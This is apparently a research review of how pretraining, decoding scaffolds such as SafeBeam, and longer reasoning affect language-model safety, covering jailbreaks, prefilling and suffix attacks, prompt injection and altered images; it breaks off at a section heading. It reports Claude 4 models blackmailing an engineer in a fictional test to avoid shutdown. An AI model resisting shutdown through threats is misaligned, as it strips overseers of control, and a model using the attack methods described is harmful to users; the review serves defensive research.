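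Researchers have increasingly moved away from having a model revise its output based only on its own critique. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots, especially in smaller models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a shift from free-form self-critique towards outside verification. Its evidence comes largely from reasoning tasks, where a program can often check an answer, but few such checks exist for whether advice is harmful.

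Other methods train the model to revise. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompting methods as brittle and trains models to work out why a statement is morally wrong. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) trained a model that reads images and text to review its first answer against a safety policy. Under one attack, fewer than 40% of its first answers were safe, compared with more than 90% of its revised answers. The model still reviews and revises its answers at inference, but it learned to do so in training.

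## Experiments that change the training and keep the decoding method

Comparisons between model families such as Llama and Qwen cannot separate the effect of training from other differences. To test more directly whether training limits a scaffold, researchers can pretrain models with the same architecture on different text and put the same scaffold around each. Differences in the results then come from what the models learned.

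Such experiments are rare because researchers have to pretrain every model themselves. Sam and colleagues used 32 high-end processors for about a week on each of their models, which had only 1.7 billion parameters.

### Safety in the pretraining text

Maini and colleagues also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, changing how the training data presented harm. Classifiers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5. The researchers left text that scored 0 unchanged and used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite text that scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the harm in context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The researchers then turned those dialogues into "moral education" articles about why such requests are wrong.

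The models next went through the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and then benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. These are the attack success rates after that last step:

| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
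| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

The five-point rise from training on only the safest text comes from one pair of training runs, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but Sam and colleagues later found the same pattern. Under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of their models without instruction tuning.

A model can also infer harmful answers from safe text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested this in an invented world of drugs and health outcomes, with models of 135 million parameters. The training text could say that a drug leads to heart failure, as a package leaflet would, but answering a request for a drug that causes heart failure counted as harmful. The researchers removed every such answer from one model's training data. The model still gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests under a prefilling attack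 and to 43.2% after benign fine-tuning, because it could reverse what it had learned about side effects. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes brought both rates close to zero but cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. So even a model that was never trained on harmful answers may give them a high probability, and a scaffold then has to handle them.

### A search that looks one token ahead

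Maini and colleagues also trained some models on text containing a special token, the harmfulness tag. They inserted it only in passages that the classifiers had marked as unsafe, at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length. A model trained to predict the next token therefore learns to expect the tag in the middle of harmful text.

SafeBeam uses that expectation as a judge:

1. Keep k partial answers. Sam and colleagues kept ten.
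2. Extend each of them with several of its most probable next tokens.
3. For every extended text, run the model one step further and record the probability that the next token would be the tag.
4. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.
5. From the rest, keep the k candidates with the highest total probability, and repeat.

Suppose k is 2 and the most likely first words of an answer about burglary are "First" (50%), "You" (30%), "Start" (15%) and "I" (5%), of which only "I" leads to a refusal. Ordinary beam search would keep "First" and "You". If those two have the highest tag probabilities, SafeBeam drops them and keeps "Start" and "I". It then tries four possible next tokens after each. If the tag probability is higher after all four continuations of "Start" than after those of "I", SafeBeam drops the "Start" continuations, leaving only the refusal.

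The refusal had to be among the most likely openings, so coverage still matters. Step 4 also judges the candidates relative to each other, so it keeps half and discards half even when all of them are harmless or all are harmful.

SafeBeam predictably needs a model trained with the tag, because a model trained without it would give the tag a meaningless probability. It is more informative to test whether a model that learns the tag late, in instruction tuning, can use it just as well.

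### Learning the tag early or late

After benign fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model that had learned the tag in pretraining and about 30% of the time against a model that had learned it only in instruction tuning. Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that models have to learn safety during pretraining.

The two models also differed in their pretraining text. The first had read the rewritten text, the refusal dialogues and the moral education, while the second had ordinary pretraining. Those texts alone had lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. It is fairer to compare each model with one that had similar pretraining text and no tag. The rate was then about 8% with the early tag and 20.0% without it, a reduction of three fifths, and about 30% with the late tag and 38.8% without it, a reduction of less than a quarter. The early tag still did better, but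 its advantage is much smaller than a direct comparison of 8% with 30% would suggest. A cleaner experiment would give both models the same safety texts and vary only when the tag appears.

Straight after pretraining, the standard model's rate was 44% and the safety-pretrained model's was 11%. Instruction tuning hid most of this gap. Maini and colleagues describe the rates after instruction tuning as near zero for all models, but they also report that benign fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, which implies it was about 10% beforehand. Benign fine-tuning raised the safety-pretrained models' rates only slightly.

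School mathematics contains no instructions for burglary, so if training on it makes a model give such instructions again, the model must have kept the ability to write them. Safety training had only made it unlikely to do so. This is the best support for the paper's claim that "alignment is not unlearning". It also counts against a strong form of the superficial alignment hypothesis, since two models with the same later training and similar scores can differ in how easily they lose what they learned.

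Safety pretraining also differs from unlearning. The most robust models were trained on a great deal of text about harmful subjects, while the model trained only on the safest text did worst. The robust models' durability seems to have come from learning to recognise harm and respond to it, which is closer to an added skill than to missing knowledge. In terms of selection, refusal dialogues improve coverage and the tag improves the judge.

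### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam and colleagues kept the same safety texts and varied when they entered pretraining. Each model read 600 billion tokens. One had the interventions from the beginning. Two others read only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of their tokens and then switched, and a fourth never switched. The researchers tested all of them with ordinary top-k sampling and with SafeBeam, at three stages:

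| Stage | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |

The best training thus depended on the scaffold around the model. A developer who tested these models without SafeBeam would probably pick one that works less well with it.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs general knowledge of language before it can benefit from safety training, and may otherwise learn shallow rules. But they suggest that SafeBeam depends on an accurate estimate of the tag's probability, which improves with every tagged passage. They acknowledge that both explanations are guesses, though internal measurements give some support to the one about SafeBeam. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell safe from harmful web text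 using only a model's internal state. The probe separated the two best in models that had seen the tag from the start of training. Without the tag, starting safety training early improved the separation only slightly.

The probe result is partly circular because GPT-4o-mini labeled the probe's data, and the classifiers that placed the tags were also trained on GPT labels. A model trained for 600 billion tokens to predict where such tags appear should be good at separating text along the same lines. That ability is useful for SafeBeam, but the result doesn't show that the model has learned a more general concept of harm. Automated judges also graded all the answers for harm and helpfulness.

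The pattern changed when the researchers added strings of characters to the requests, optimised against each model to make it begin its answer with "Sure". With SafeBeam, the models that had started at 20% or 60% resisted much better than the one that had started at 0%. With ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference. The earliest start is best for SafeBeam on plain requests but not under this attack, and Sam and colleagues do not explain why. The attack did not try to lower the tag's probability, though someone who knew about SafeBeam presumably would.

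When the tags were introduced early, SafeBeam also refused or cut off somewhat more answers to ordinary harmless requests, although more of the answers that got through were helpful. With ordinary sampling, the early start slightly increased compliance with the same requests. The extra refusals therefore seem to come from combining the tag with the search, not from the safety texts alone. In Maini and colleagues' earlier test on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, safety pretraining did not increase refusals, though they mention a modest drawback in their introduction.

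### Timing or quantity

Models that start the interventions earlier also train on more modified text: 600 billion tokens for a start at 0% of training, 480 billion at 20%, and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues concede this but answer that more safety text did not always make a model safer. That holds for ordinary sampling, where models with later starts were often safer, but not for SafeBeam on plain requests. There, the model trained on the most tagged text was also the safest, so quantity could explain the result as well as timing could.

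An experiment at EPFL in Switzerland separated the two. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, gave a one-billion-parameter model two extra blocks of 500 million tokens, one of filtered web text and one of safety text, with harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. One copy of the model read the safety text last and the other read it first. Both then had identical instruction tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The preference data concerned general helpfulness, and training on them eroded refusals. These are the losses, in percentage points:

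| Set of harmful requests | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 34.8 | 50.7 |

Order therefore matters even when the amount of text is the same. This is consistent with Sam and colleagues' finding that a later start often works better with ordinary sampling, but it does not explain why an early start works better with SafeBeam, because Lu and colleagues did not test a scaffold.

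Their main experiment also shows why a test of the finished model can mislead. They trained six copies of the model, each on a different final block of text, and after instruction tuning all six behaved almost identically. The copy trained on safety text refused no more harmful requests than the copy trained on ordinary web text. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers lowered it by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively, although both copies learned the arithmetic equally well.

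The advantage also depended on how much safety text the model was trained on. On a slightly different set of prompts, it was 9.1 points when safety text made up about 1% of the training data, 3.0 points at 0.1%, which is within the noise, and about 0.5 points at 0.01%. The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, and a harm classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were. Much of what survived was a general tendency to refuse. A safety scaffold could use that tendency to stop bad answers, but it would be less useful for distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones.

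### Repeating the result with other models

Shang and colleagues retested Maini and colleagues' released model, SafeLM, against SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size and architecture. They gave both models the same safety training and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. SafeLM largely kept its safety and SmolLM2 did not, which supports the original finding. But SafeLM was much less capable. It averaged 27.4% on three tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, while a version of SmolLM2 that had learned safety from SafeLM averaged 48.2%.

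In Maini and colleagues' own tests, safety pretraining barely changed performance. Their model averaged 42.9% on nine benchmarks, against 42.8% for one trained on ordinary text with the same set-up. SafeLM and the released SmolLM2 therefore probably differ in more than the safety texts, for instance in how much pretraining they had. If so, Shang and colleagues' comparison overstates how much safety pretraining lowers performance, and is also a less reliable test of its benefits. They did show that the benefits can extend to larger models, since using SafeLM as a teacher also improved Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

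Li, Tang and colleagues added safety verdicts to the pretraining text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, with a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, after every passage of up to about 100 words. The token that ends a text followed each unsafe verdict. After matching instruction tuning, the model judged its own answers as it wrote them and stopped when it found harm, with no special search. Under prefilling attacks and optimised prompts, it was safer than both SafeLM and a standard model with safety training. The method resembles a self-critique loop practised from the start of training. As in the other studies, the instruction tuning changed along with the pretraining, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of early practice.

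### Whether early dispositions survive in larger models

Most studies of larger models omit scaffolds and test whether a disposition learned early in training remains at the end of training. Many use midtraining, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning in which the model trains on more pretraining-style documents.

Tice and colleagues found that such dispositions can survive later training and need not be learned early. Before instruction tuning, their 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action in 45% of multiple-choice scenarios, compared with 31% for a model whose data had little discussion of AI and 9% for one trained on many stories of well-behaved AI. After identical later training, a model trained on the stories throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one trained on them only in the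 last 1% of its training before instruction tuning. The later training did not include the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports that most of the effect of training a model on stories about AI disappeared after it was trained to reason. The test used a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One version was trained on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' stories of well-behaved AI, another on stories of badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code, without safety training. On questions like those in the stories, the versions still differed in the expected order, but by less than before. On realistic conversations, the two versions trained on stories usually scored about the same. On tasks where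 the model acted as an agent, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

Anthropic got a more lasting effect with different documents. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, whereas the test gave the model tools and let it act. The researchers concluded that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining where safety training has gaps. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories of admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out its intended character, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement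 learning.

In the same work, later training alone, on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas, lowered the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A disposition that looks fixed after one kind of safety training may therefore change with better training data. If a scaffold fails on a model with weak safety training, better safety training might still help, without new pretraining.

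A very small amount of contrary training data can also override dispositions from midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The largest model read 190 million tokens about a charter for deciding which crew deserves each job. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable one. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second run, 164 of the examples demonstrated choosing profit over the charter, and the rate fell to 13%.

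This test is harder than benign fine-tuning because the new examples contradict what the model learned earlier. Most conditions had only one training run, and choosing crews for ships is a very different task from refusing harmful requests, such as one from a burglar. But the largest model had over sixty times as many parameters as SafeLM, and its size did not prevent the new training from weakening what it had learned.

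In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter's rules about as often as the model that continued to follow them. Some reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning quoted the charter while working out an answer and then chose the cheaper crew. Such models have become unlikely to make the right choice, but they still have the knowledge needed to judge it. Prompting the model through a scaffold to check each choice against the charter might recover the lost behaviour, though Baines and colleagues did not try this.

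## Experiments that give the model more time to reason

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its operator can make that reasoning longer without changing the weights. Longer reasoning can therefore serve as a safety measure, and a convenient one, since many operators already pay for it to get better answers. It is less clear whether this measure works, because some of Baines and colleagues' models quoted the charter in their reasoning and still disobeyed it.

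### From a written rule to an answer

Suppose a prompt tells a model to summarise a document and ignore any instructions in it, and the document contains an instruction. The model may follow that instruction if it answers immediately, but if it reasons first, it can restate the rule, notice the instruction, and conclude that it should ignore it. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so the model samples its answer from P(answer | prompt, reasoning) instead of P(answer | prompt). A self-critique loop changes the context similarly, but only after the model has written an answer.

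In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) set out four conditions for extra reasoning to protect a model against attacks. The model must distinguish the parts of its context, so that it doesn't mistake data for instructions. There must be a rule that covers the case. The model must know that rule, from the prompt or from training. Finally, it must apply the rule to the input, which under attack may look very unlike its training data. Their results bear only on this last condition. Even then, the model reasons from its own interpretation of the input, so if it mistakes an altered photograph of a ball for a cube, any further reasoning starts from that mistake.

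### OpenAI's tests on o1

Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, the company's first reasoning models, without training them against the attacks. In the simplest tasks, the researchers prompted the model to solve a mathematics problem and ignore everything between two tags. The attacker controlled the text between the tags and tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings where the model answered a question using a web page that contained injected instructions. In a few tests the success rate rose before it fell, probably because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction.

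The results on harmful requests were mixed. The prompt did not state the policy, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in safety training. Longer reasoning helped almost steadily against a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks. But an automated attacker that could keep rewording its request succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity in the policy. For example, advice on online privacy has good and bad uses, and a request for it with no sign of bad intent may not break any rule. If they are right, the model can't resolve such cases by reasoning longer, because the policy is unclear.

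Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a violation at the lowest of five reasoning levels, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, but success rates at the top three levels were within two percentage points of each other. Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs is useful, but it is much weaker protection than the near-zero attack success rates on the arithmetic tasks.

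More reasoning also helped only on average. At every level but the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest than in typical cases. Long reasoning can be a sign that the model is stuck.

The weakest results came from altered images. A version of o1 with vision classified pictures from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs altered to fool Google's Bard. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. Any wrong label counts as a successful attack, so these figures include mistakes the model would have made on the original photographs. But the model was much more accurate on the originals, so the alterations caused most of the remaining errors.

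### Smaller open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the text experiments on twelve open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning with a method called budget forcing. If a model stops reasoning before using its budget of tokens, the program adds "Wait," and the model continues. When the budget runs out, the program ends the reasoning and adds "Final Answer:".

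Raising the reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens helped most where the prompt stated the rule. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, ignored injected instructions about 35% of the time with the smallest budget and 75% with the largest. It protected a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time with the smallest budget and 80% with the largest. Part of these gains may arise because 100 tokens are barely enough for a model to restate the task.

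Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every reasoning budget. Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning generally makes the system less secure if attackers can read it, because the reasoning may contain harmful or secret material.

### The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis

McDonald and colleagues wanted to explain why reasoning helped so much less against altered images than against hostile text. Under their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, extra computation at inference helps more when the model's training data better reflect the components of the attacked input. The model need not have seen those components together. A model that has learned to follow instructions and has also trained on altered images may be able to follow an instruction about an altered image. If the hypothesis is right, models that are already robust should gain most from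 extra computation.

In one of their examples, three vision models described an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which never saw the picture. The least robust model described a colourful abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" however long it reasoned. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck. Given that description, Claude chose "redshank", another water bird, when it reasoned a little and "American coot" when it reasoned more. The extra reasoning helped only when the description preserved enough detail from the picture. Across the whole set, Claude did better with little reasoning and a robust model's descriptions than o1 did with maximum reasoning.

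The three vision models all belong to the LLaVA family, which connects an image encoder to a language model. They differ in adversarial training, which means training on altered images together with the right outputs:

| Model | Adversarial training | Average score on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 1.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light fine-tuning of the image encoder | 20.1 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Large-scale encoder pretraining, then instruction tuning | 61.5 |

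### Repeating the rule

These are not reasoning models, so McDonald and colleagues first added computation by making the prompt longer. Each model had to name the shape, colour or texture of an object in one word. The prompt told it to trust an accompanying caption over the image if they conflicted, and the caption gave the correct answer, for example "A round soccer ball sits in the grass." The researchers left out the rule and caption, or included the rule with the caption repeated up to five times. They then counted how many steps a gradient-based attack needed to produce the wrong answer, averaged over twelve combinations of image and question:

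| Model | No rule or caption | Caption once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained the most, both in number of steps and in proportion. The successful attacks also differed between models. The change that fooled LLaVA-v1.5 looked like noise and left the ball round. In the altered picture that fooled Delta2, the ball had become box-shaped, so the attacker had to supply something closer to real evidence.

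Most of Delta2's improvement came from adding the rule and the first caption. Going from one caption to five added 12.4 steps, not much more than the standard errors of 8 to 10 steps. Some of the improvement may not depend on what the captions say. When the researchers replaced them with random tokens, Delta2's step count still rose from 15.5 to a peak of 37.5, then fell to 27.5 at the longest setting. That check used one image and two runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a written rule helps a robust model more, but weaker evidence about how much repeating the caption helps.

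McDonald and colleagues also tested the hypothesis with smaller alterations. FARE was trained on images in which each colour value changed by at most 2 parts in 255, whereas the attacks in the table could change it by up to 64. With a limit of 16, FARE's count rose from 18.8 steps without the rule to 27.2 with five captions. In a variant with a limit of 8, it rose from 63.0 to 86.3. The rule thus helped more as the images came closer to those FARE was trained on, as the hypothesis predicts.

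A rule can also fail to help even a robust model. In another test, the attacker tried to make the models repeat an insult written on a picture, and the prompt told them to describe only the parts of the picture that weren't text. When the researchers had already written a correct description as the start of the answer, the rule made the insult much less likely in Delta2, made little difference in FARE and did not protect LLaVA-v1.5. Without that opening, the rule had little effect on any of the models.

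### Reasoning about altered images

McDonald and colleagues then returned to the Attack-Bard photographs and compared direct answers with answers that followed a written description of the image. The three LLaVA models chose among 30 labels. Two much larger models, with no special robustness training, chose among 1,000. These are the percentages of correct answers without and with reasoning:

| Model | Original photographs | Altered photographs |
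|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 63.5 → 68.5 | 27.0 → 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 57.0 → 67.5 | 13.0 → 18.0 |

On the altered photographs, only FARE and Delta2 had gains that met the study's significance threshold of 0.01. LLaVA-v1.5's p-value was 0.042, which would pass the more common threshold of 0.05. It gained 6.5 points and Delta2 gained 11.0, a difference of nine photographs out of 200. Judging from the p-values, that is about one standard error, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that the robust model gained more. The pattern across the table is more convincing, because reasoning helped FARE and Delta2 as much on altered photographs as on the originals, while the other three models each lost about half of the benefit or more. Those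 three included the two largest models, so size alone did not preserve the benefit.

The cleanest comparison used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a vision model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues tested it as released and after light adversarial fine-tuning of its vision encoder, keeping the language model the same. Thousands of tokens of reasoning significantly improved accuracy on altered photographs only with the fine-tuned encoder. One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. With the fine-tuned encoder, the model mentioned the snout 28 times and answered correctly. With the original encoder, it mentioned the snout four times, concluded that there wasn't one and answered wrongly.

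Even here, more initial robustness did not always mean more benefit from reasoning. Some fine-tuning settings produced models that did better on altered images with almost no reasoning but gained less from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement. These models also did worse on unaltered images. The simple version of the hypothesis, that the most robust model always gains most, therefore seems too strong.

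### From altered images to harmful requests

All these image tests measure whether a model can still identify what is in a picture, not what its values are. A model that identifies pictures correctly may still help with a harmful request. The three LLaVA models also differ in more than robustness. Delta2 had different encoder pretraining and instruction tuning, and without reasoning it was less accurate than LLaVA-v1.5 on the original photographs. The InternVL comparison avoids most of this problem, but it covers only one model and one set of 200 pictures.

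The idea that reasoning can only use information the model has kept from the input plausibly carries over. SafeBeam similarly depends on training, since its search needs a model that has learned the harmfulness tag. But a plain request for burglary instructions reaches every model intact. If a model complies, the more likely causes are that it doesn't connect the request with harm, or that it does and answers anyway. Adversarial training on images addresses neither cause. The hypothesis may apply better to requests disguised in an unfamiliar form, but McDonald and colleagues did not test that.

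### Turning reasoning on and off

Some recent models can answer with or without reasoning, which allows a comparison at fixed weights. Several studies did this with the Qwen3 models. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, and *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used harmful requests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, put written rules in the prompt, about ten on safety and ten on style and content for each of five uses, such as children's stories and health advice. The table gives the percentage of unsafe or rule-breaking answers without and with reasoning:

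| Qwen3 parameters | Latif and colleagues | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | Zhang and colleagues, written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1 → 52.8 | – | 43.5 → 47.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7 → 40.8 | – | 44.7 → 47.4 |
| 4 billion | 16.4 → 18.9 | – | 40.9 → 36.5 |
| 8 billion | 18.3 → 20.0 | 35.4 → 41.4 | 37.5 → 33.3 |
| 14 billion | – | 32.3 → 35.6 | 35.7 → 30.0 |
| 32 billion | – | 30.9 → 41.5 | 31.3 → 28.2 |

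Reasoning made the answers less safe in both sets of harmful requests, although the 8-billion-parameter result from Latif and colleagues narrowly missed statistical significance. When the prompt included written rules, reasoning helped every model with at least 4 billion parameters. This is consistent with the idea that a model needs both a rule to reason about and enough ability to apply it. But the studies also used different requests and judges, so the rules may not be the only reason their results differed.

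Other tests found more mixed results. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made the smallest Qwen3 model and the one with 235 billion parameters riskier, but made the mid-sized ones safer. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), reasoning tended to make ten models less safe on plain harmful requests but protected most of them against prefilling attacks. One such attack on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 35.2% of the time without reasoning and never with it.

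The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-14B go through extra rounds of thinking, which left the share of rule-breaking answers at 30%. They then tried ALIGN3, in which the model first works out a helpful answer, then revises its reasoning against the safety rules, and finally checks all the rules before answering. This lowered the share to 23.6% with almost the same number of tokens, and the answers were slightly more helpful.

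### How much the reasoning decides

A model's decision to refuse may largely precede its visible reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse in its final answer, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The first word alone was a poor predictor of the outcome. When they cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model answer several times from there, its decision on whether to refuse was nearly always the same.

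In 15% to 34% of cases, the reasoning looked undecided, swinging between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues measured the chance of refusal before and after each swing, and 71% to 92% of the swings had no significant effect on it. They point out that an early decision isn't necessarily a bad one, because many requests are easy to classify. But turning reasoning on did not make any of the four models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three complied with more of both, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

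Other experiments tested scaffolds that insert safety checks or reminders into the reasoning. One was Progressive Self-Reflection, which had worked well on a pretrained-only Llama. On a deliberately hard set of requests, it left the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B unchanged at 86.9%. It cut the rate for Olmo-3-7B-Think from 70.6% to 38.0%, but also raised that model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 21.2% to 43.5%. For GPT-OSS-20B, attack success rose slightly, from 26.5% to 29.8%.

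If the outcome is mostly settled early, a scaffold should intervene early. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports that steering only the first one to three steps of reasoning sharply lowered attack success. The paper attributes this to earlier safety behaviour that reasoning training doesn't fully erase. Ri and colleagues got a smaller improvement on Qwen3-8B by adding a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning. Attack success fell from 86.9% to 68.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0% to 13.5%.

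### Reasoning without safety training

Nearly all of these models had some safety training before anyone lengthened their reasoning. The nearest thing to a test without it comes from OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers released versions from many stages of training. Latif and colleagues measured how often the 7-billion-parameter versions gave unsafe answers to SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The pretrained-only model did so 39.0% of the time. The "RL-Zero" versions went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and their results depended heavily on what that training rewarded:

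| Reinforcement learning on | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| General tasks | 55.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| A mixture | 20.2% |
| Following instructions | 10.3% |

Learning to reason about mathematics barely changed the rate, and on a second set of requests the rate rose from 35.4% to 39.2%. The large improvement from training on instructions is harder to interpret, because that training may have changed much besides the model's reasoning. The versions with full post-training were safer still, at 3.9% for the ordinary assistant and 7.6% for the reasoning model. Latif and colleagues did not vary the length of reasoning in the RL-Zero models, so the comparison shows the effects of different training, not of more time to think.

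Developers can also teach a model to reason about safety through deliberative alignment, which trains it on examples of a reasoning model working through a safety policy before answering. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small instruction-tuned models this way, using several teacher models. The students learned the style of reasoning but still gave harmful answers. For many of the requests where they failed, though, more than half of eight fresh attempts were safe, so the models could produce safe answers and the difficulty was choosing one.

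Picking the answer a student was most confident in raised attack success by 46% to 87% relative to a single sample. A better method compared each student's internal state with that of the same model before safety training. The internal states for harmful answers tended to be closer to the earlier model's, which suggests that these answers came from dispositions the new training had not replaced. Picking the answer whose internal state least resembled the earlier model's cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three sets of attacks, and the improvement persisted when the students had further reinforcement learning. After the first stage of training, the same selection rule also reduced scores by 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge.

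## Safety supplied from outside the model

Pathmanathan and Huang's models could often write a safe answer, so the scaffold only had to pick it out. If the underlying model hardly ever writes one, a scaffold can use a second model to guide it token by token, or to check the text and block or replace it.

### Adding what a small model learned

Emulated fine-tuning uses a large pretrained-only model and two versions of a small one, before and after tuning. The difference between the small versions shows what the tuning changed, and the program adds that difference to the large model's token scores:

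new score = large model's score + (tuned small model's score − untuned small model's score).

Scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant. The sum therefore multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities, and the program rescales the results so that they add up to one. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to Mitchell and colleagues and describes the difference between the small models' scores as a reward for each token.

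Suppose an answer to the burglary request can begin with only three tokens, of which "I" leads to a refusal:

| Token | Large model | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Added to score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 90% | 60% | 5% | −2.48 | 28% |
| "You" | 8% | 30% | 5% | −1.79 | 5% |
| "I" | 2% | 10% | 90% | +2.20 | 67% |

The refusal is now the most likely opening. The small models multiplied the odds of "I" against "First" by 108, just as a judge multiplies the odds of safe to unsafe, so the result still depends on the large model's original probabilities. If the large model had given "I" a probability of 0.02%, the small models would have raised it to only about 2%.

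Berdoz and colleagues compared emulated fine-tuning with best-of-two sampling on six preference datasets, using a reward model to score the answers. Emulated fine-tuning scored higher for all four models on five of the datasets. Best-of-two sampling scored slightly higher on the sixth, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

### Handing over when the large model is unsure

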